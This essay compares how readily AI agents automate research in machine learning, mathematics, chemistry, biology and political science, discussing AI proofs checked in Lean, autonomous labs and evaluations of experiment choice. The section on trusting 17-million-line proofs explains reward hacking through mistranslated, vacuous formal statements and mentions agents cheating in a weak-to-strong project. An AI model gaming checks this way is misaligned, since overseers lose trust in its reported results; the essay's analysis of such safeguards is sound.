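The case for early automation is that machine learning differs from other sciences in having digital material, short experiments and many results that a program can score. Researchers in every science disagree about which questions matter, so that doesn't set machine learning apart. The table compares machine learning with four other kinds of research.

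| | Is the work digital? | Wait for a result | Cost of one attempt | How to check a result | Who judges its importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Almost entirely | Under a second for a kernel, months for a frontier run | From pennies to hundreds of millions of dollars | A score for speed or loss, expert judgement for explanations and safety | Managers, other researchers, users |
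| Mathematics | Entirely | Minutes to about a day for a formal proof | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 for many recent AI results | A program can check every step of a formal proof | Other mathematicians |
| Materials chemistry | No, it needs powders, furnaces, and hands or robots | Minutes to days | Materials and time on equipment | Measurements that often need an expert to interpret them | Chemists, manufacturers |
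| Biology and medicine | No, it needs cells, animals or patients | Days for cells, years for patients | From a few weeks of laboratory work to a large clinical trial | Noisy measurements, and trials to find out whether a drug works | Biologists, doctors, regulators |
| Social science with existing data | Almost entirely | Hours for an analysis, years for the effects of a new policy | Little beyond the researcher's time | Others can rerun the analysis, but no program can confirm what caused what | Other social scientists |

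Mathematics rates at least as well as machine learning in almost every column of the table. If these features determine how easy a field is to automate, AI should have made at least as much progress in mathematics as in machine learning.

### Mathematics and the proofs of autumn 2026

A mathematician doesn't have to wait for an experiment to test a new idea. Each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones, and if someone writes the proof in a precise enough language, a program such as Lean can check every step. Lean gives the same result each time, so a wrong proof won't pass by luck, however many an agent tries. By contrast, an agent that tries a hundred useless ways of ordering documents will usually find one that seems to help.

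On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. Take a long list of equations of the form

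$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$$

and suppose that some choice of the unknowns satisfies 99% of them. Khot conjectured that even finding a choice that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard too. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that OpenAI's proof comes with a formal version in Lean. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory.

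The proof did more than combine known techniques. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told Aaronson, her husband, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing a message with redundancy, and earlier attempts at a proof had stalled because of the limitations of known codes.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math*. It counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same as successful ones, then

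$$\text{cost per full solution} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}} \approx \frac{\$100}{0.059}\ \text{to}\ \frac{\$1{,}000}{0.059}$$

or about $1,700 to $17,000. OpenAI could afford to fail on most of the problems because each failure was so cheap.

The Riemann hypothesis took far more work. Proposed in 1859, it is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. One of OpenAI's October results had shown that there are no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis made with Claude. The proof followed months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The night before the release,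 someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure, as he recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Within days, OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. In the post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field.

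### How to trust 17 million lines

Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody has read it all, yet a day after its release the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
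2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof does not exploit a flaw in Lean. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The first and third checks guard against the form that reward hacking takes in mathematics. Suppose an agent earns a reward for any proof that Lean accepts, but someone mistranslates the problem into Lean, so that the formal statement covers only numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so almost any claim about them is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% had a complete Lean certificate, but Leech and colleagues point out that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn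 three proofs and repaired another 14.

An expert still has to read the statement, but it can be very short. The statement of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function is nine lines long, while the paper is 199 pages. Machine learning has no comparably short statement to check, and people had to examine what the agents had actually done to catch the cheating in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project.

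### Is mathematics the easier field?

AI has solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the better of two agents achieved only 15% of the gain from a training method that a human team had recently published. These results are not an entirely fair basis for concluding that AI is better at mathematics than at machine learning research.

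OpenAI used an internal model, while Epoch AI tested public ones. InnovationEval also gave its agents a single problem. If they had the same 6% chance of success as OpenAI's model had on a typical mathematics problem, the chance that both would fail is

$$0.94^2 \approx 0.88$$

so two failures are what one would expect even if the fields were equally hard. The real difference may be how many failures each field can afford. An InnovationEval attempt used up to 3,000 GPU-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $6,000. At a 6% success rate, one success would cost about $100,000, before anyone repeated the runs to rule out luck. Parts of machine learning have much cheaper attempts, of course, and there agents do very well. Speeding up a kernel is probably easier than any open problem in mathematics.

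The new code in the Unique Games proof also bears on Narayanan's view that models lag in creativity because no test can reward it. OpenAI needed only a way to tell whether a proof was right, not a test of creativity, because the problem was hard enough that a correct proof had to contain something new. Jaffe and Sherburn found no new component in any of the roughly 2,100 machine learning solutions and experiments they examined. If models can invent an unfamiliar code when a proof requires one, this lack of invention may be partly due to small budgets and noisy feedback.

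Machine learning has one advantage over mathematics. A company can use a training recipe nobody understands, as long as it works and the resulting model is safe. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, so a proof nobody can follow gives them only part of what they want.

### Understanding and importance once proofs are cheap

The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. She then worked on it almost full-time for several weeks with Khot, other leading experts and GPT-6 Astra. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, her three-hour public lecture on the proof in early November did not reach the soundness analysis, a central part of the argument.

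Some AI proofs are easier to understand. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence used a Claude model to prove a conjecture of Aaronson's about quantum computing. By the time Aaronson wrote about the proof, experts had understood it and written an exposition. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had also worked through OpenAI's October result on the zeta function within two weeks. By contrast, Torres reports that written versions of the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

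The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide what to do about papers whose own authors may not understand them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably couldn't say why they had chosen the question or what to study next. For its 2027 conference, STOC therefore adopted these rules as an experiment:

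- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Authors give their names, and the organisers publish every submission.
- An author must explain each paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may all use language models, but they have to disclose how, and reviewers must not let a model replace their own judgement.

The video has to last about 20 to 30 minutes and show the author. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper because of a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits. A few years ago that would have been an odd way to treat a correct proof of an important theorem, but it makes sense if correct proofs are plentiful and the committee has little time to discuss them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list shows 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read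 each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, twice as many as before.

A talk can reveal whether an author understands a proof. Whether the theorem matters is harder to test, and here STOC has no new method. Authors have to explain the importance of their results in the video, and the committee then argues about it, as it always has. OpenAI's October release contains a good example of how strange such judgements can be. Its model found a way to multiply two $n$-digit numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps. In Aaronson's tongue-in-cheek version, the new running time is about

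$$n\,(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$$

For numbers with a billion digits, and ignoring constant factors, this saves about one step in three trillion. Engineers wouldn't bother with so small a gain, but theorists care because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Lean can check whether the result is correct, but not how much it matters.

People had also chosen the problems that OpenAI's model solved. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told The Washington Post (2026) that it is a misconception that mathematicians just "pull a conjecture from a box and try to prove it". OpenAI's 4,000 problems were conjectures that mathematicians had come up with over decades. Khot's conjecture was valuable long before anyone proved it, because it explained why many different optimisation problems seemed hard. An AI system that did all of a mathematician's work would also have to come up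 with conjectures like that.

Submissions in machine learning are also rising sharply, but the field has no proof checker to verify the results. According to STOC, submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR's reviewers have to decide both whether the results are true and whether they matter.

### Materials chemistry: robots and furnaces

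Chemists have automated parts of the research loop with robots. A well-known attempt is A-Lab, which Ceder, Zeng and colleagues described in 2023. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, it combines robots with databases of calculated properties, recipes learned from published papers, and software that interprets the results and chooses what to try next. For each target, it works roughly like this:

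1. Calculations predict that a compound nobody has made should be stable.
2. A program that has learned from published recipes proposes which powders to mix and how hot to heat them.
3. Robots mix and grind the powders and put them in a furnace.
4. A program identifies the product from the way it scatters X-rays.
5. If the product contains too little of the target, the software proposes another recipe.

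The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes a 17-day continuous run in which A-Lab attempted 58 targets, or about 3.4 a day, and reportedly made 41 new compounds. Karpathy's autoresearch agent runs about 290 five-minute experiments a day on a single GPU.

The figure of 41 is disputed. In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reviewed the reported products and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought most were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the calculations assumed. They also argued that software could not yet interpret this kind of X-ray data reliably. The robots and much of the chemistry had worked, but the identification of the products was weak. In this field, checking that identification requires someone who knows how easily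 one crystal can be mistaken for another.

The time a reaction takes limits how much robots can speed up such research. Suppose a synthesis takes four hours of weighing, mixing and analysis and twelve hours in a furnace. If robots and software did the four hours of work instantly, each result would arrive after twelve hours instead of sixteen, which is 1.33 times as fast. With more furnaces, the laboratory could run ten syntheses at once, but a chemist who needs one result before planning the next would still wait twelve hours. Better software can shorten a training run, but the furnace time stays the same unless someone finds a different reaction.

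Some chemistry is much faster. The review describes a robotic system called LineOne that makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices per workday. The first devices it made were organic solar cells. A related system varied ten settings when preparing another kind of solar cell and reached efficiencies above 23%. Efficiency is a number, so this is close to tuning the settings of a training program.

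In a 2026 project that went further, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The robots tested an average of about 6,000 mixtures per round, but the model could learn from the results only between rounds, so it had few chances to change its approach.

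### Biology and medicine

Experiments take longer in biology, so the choice of the next one matters more. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well agents make that choice, using 20 decisions from the records of wet labs working on drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the agent receives the records available when the lab had to decide, and must interpret them or commit to a next step. Its answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab concluded and did.

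GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The agents were better at interpreting evidence than at using it to make decisions. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, such as what a measurement represented, and 21% of those for choosing or ranking.

In one task, a compound that kills cells had switched on a signal soon after the researchers applied it. The records didn't show whether the signal caused the cells' death or merely accompanied it. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that would settle this but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues added one sentence telling Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. Astra then met 15 of the 20 scoring criteria, up from 4. Similar hints on four other tasks also led Astra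 to the laboratory's decision.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models contain the biological knowledge but don't reliably apply it. That seems right but incomplete, because whoever wrote the hints knew the answers, and knowing what to pay attention to is a large part of judgement.

The low scores may understate what the agents can do. The three people who built the test work for Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce this kind of data for AI developers and so benefits if models appear to need it. They reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which lowered the scores. The criteria also treat the laboratory's decision as correct, though another good biologist might have chosen differently, and no biologists took the test for comparison. The 41% score is therefore a poor measure of how far agents are from human level. The gap between the scores for interpreting and choosing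 is more informative, because both scores come from the same agents and the same records.

Opus 5.5 beat human experts on TasteVal, where it could run about 24 experiments within 40 GPU-hours and correct its mistakes as it went. A biologist whose experiments took two weeks each would need 48 weeks to run 24 in a row. At that pace, an agent that relies on correcting its mistakes quickly would lose most of its advantage. Reilly and colleagues consider choosing the right experiment perhaps the most important ability for agents in biology, because cells grow and respond at their own pace.

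Medicine is slower still. The US Food and Drug Administration describes three main phases of clinical trials before a drug's approval. Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, takes several months. Phase 2 takes between several months and two years, and Phase 3 takes one to four years. Even with no gaps between them, the three phases take roughly two to seven years. AI could shorten the gaps, find suitable patients sooner and, above all, pick better drugs to test. But measuring how many patients survive for five years still takes five years, and enrolling more patients makes the result more precise without producing it any sooner.

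Medical researchers also run proxy experiments. For example, they may predict survival from whether a tumour shrinks, which they can see within months. This carries the same risk as testing a new network design on a small model, since a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

### Political science

An AI agent can access everything that most social scientists who study existing data need. In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall was impressed that AI could collect data, run an analysis and write it up as a paper. By November, he thought this was almost trivial. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) then tested whether models could also decide what to study and how.

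They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model wrote 15 proposals, after seeing summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and Hall's former adviser. Human and AI graders then compared each model's proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. The human graders were doctoral candidates in American politics. They answered two questions about each pair:

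- Which design would answer its own question more convincingly?
- Which study would teach us more about something important, if nobody knew the answer yet?

On the first question, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time. Early models tended to suggest comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost every new frontier model beat Snyder's papers more than half the time. These models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected, much as in a randomised trial. A standard example is comparing districts where a candidate narrowly won with districts where a similar candidate narrowly lost.

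On the second question, the models still mostly lost, but the human graders did not consistently agree with one another about the quality of the questions. Hall and Myers suggest there may be no fixed standard for a model to reach, and that people may value a question partly because a person thought of it. Before they talked, the safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed only slightly more often than chance, so political science may not be unusual in this lack of agreement.

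The result on designs is impressive but has limits. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have become much stricter about cause and effect since then. His published designs also had to work with existing data, whereas a model can propose an elegant natural experiment that needs records nobody kept. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to try carrying out a sample of the proposals.

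### Easier by nature, first in line, or one of several

These results count against the idea that machine learning is uniquely easy to automate, because AI has achieved more on the hardest open problems in mathematics than on those in machine learning. Machine learning could still be ahead in routine tasks, but there is no common measure of how much of a mathematician's or a machine learning engineer's daily work agents can do.

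Investment alone does not seem to explain the order. AI companies want to automate their own research at least as much as they want theorems, yet agents do not invent training methods as readily as they prove theorems. Investment may still have helped in mathematics, where AI companies have also put in a lot of effort. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and several start-ups. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says companies see a key to general intelligence in combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. If so, they invested in mathematics partly because it is easy to check, and the effects of investment and easy checking are hard to separate there.

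Political science is a cleaner test of the first-in-line explanation, because no AI company is known to have made it a priority. The explanation predicts that models won't improve at political science until a company does, but their research designs improved over about the same period as their mathematics and their machine learning experiments. Skill at spotting misleading comparisons probably carries over from one field to another. The improvement also counts against the view that only fields with an automatic score can be automated early, since no program can score a research design. Graduate students can recognise a good one, however, and that may be enough to train a model.

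The evidence therefore fits best with machine learning being one of several fields in which agents can access the material they work on and a person or a test can quickly tell good work from bad. These conditions hold for some parts of a field more than others. In mathematics, they fit proofs better than conjectures; in political science, research designs better than research questions; and in machine learning, writing kernels better than explaining why a model lies. In biology, they fit reading the data but not yet choosing what to do next.

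That last gap still depends partly on which field AI companies try to automate first. They can train models on their own research records, while biologists' equivalent records are spread across the archives of many separate laboratories. Astra's response to one-sentence hints suggests that training on such records might help a lot. An AI company could test this by training a model on thousands of real laboratory decisions and evaluating it on decisions from laboratories outside the training data. If the model chose experiments about as well as experienced biologists, the present gap would be mostly due to AI companies' priorities. But the model would still have to wait for cell cultures to grow, so it would have far fewer chances to learn from its own mistakes than an agent that trains small language models.
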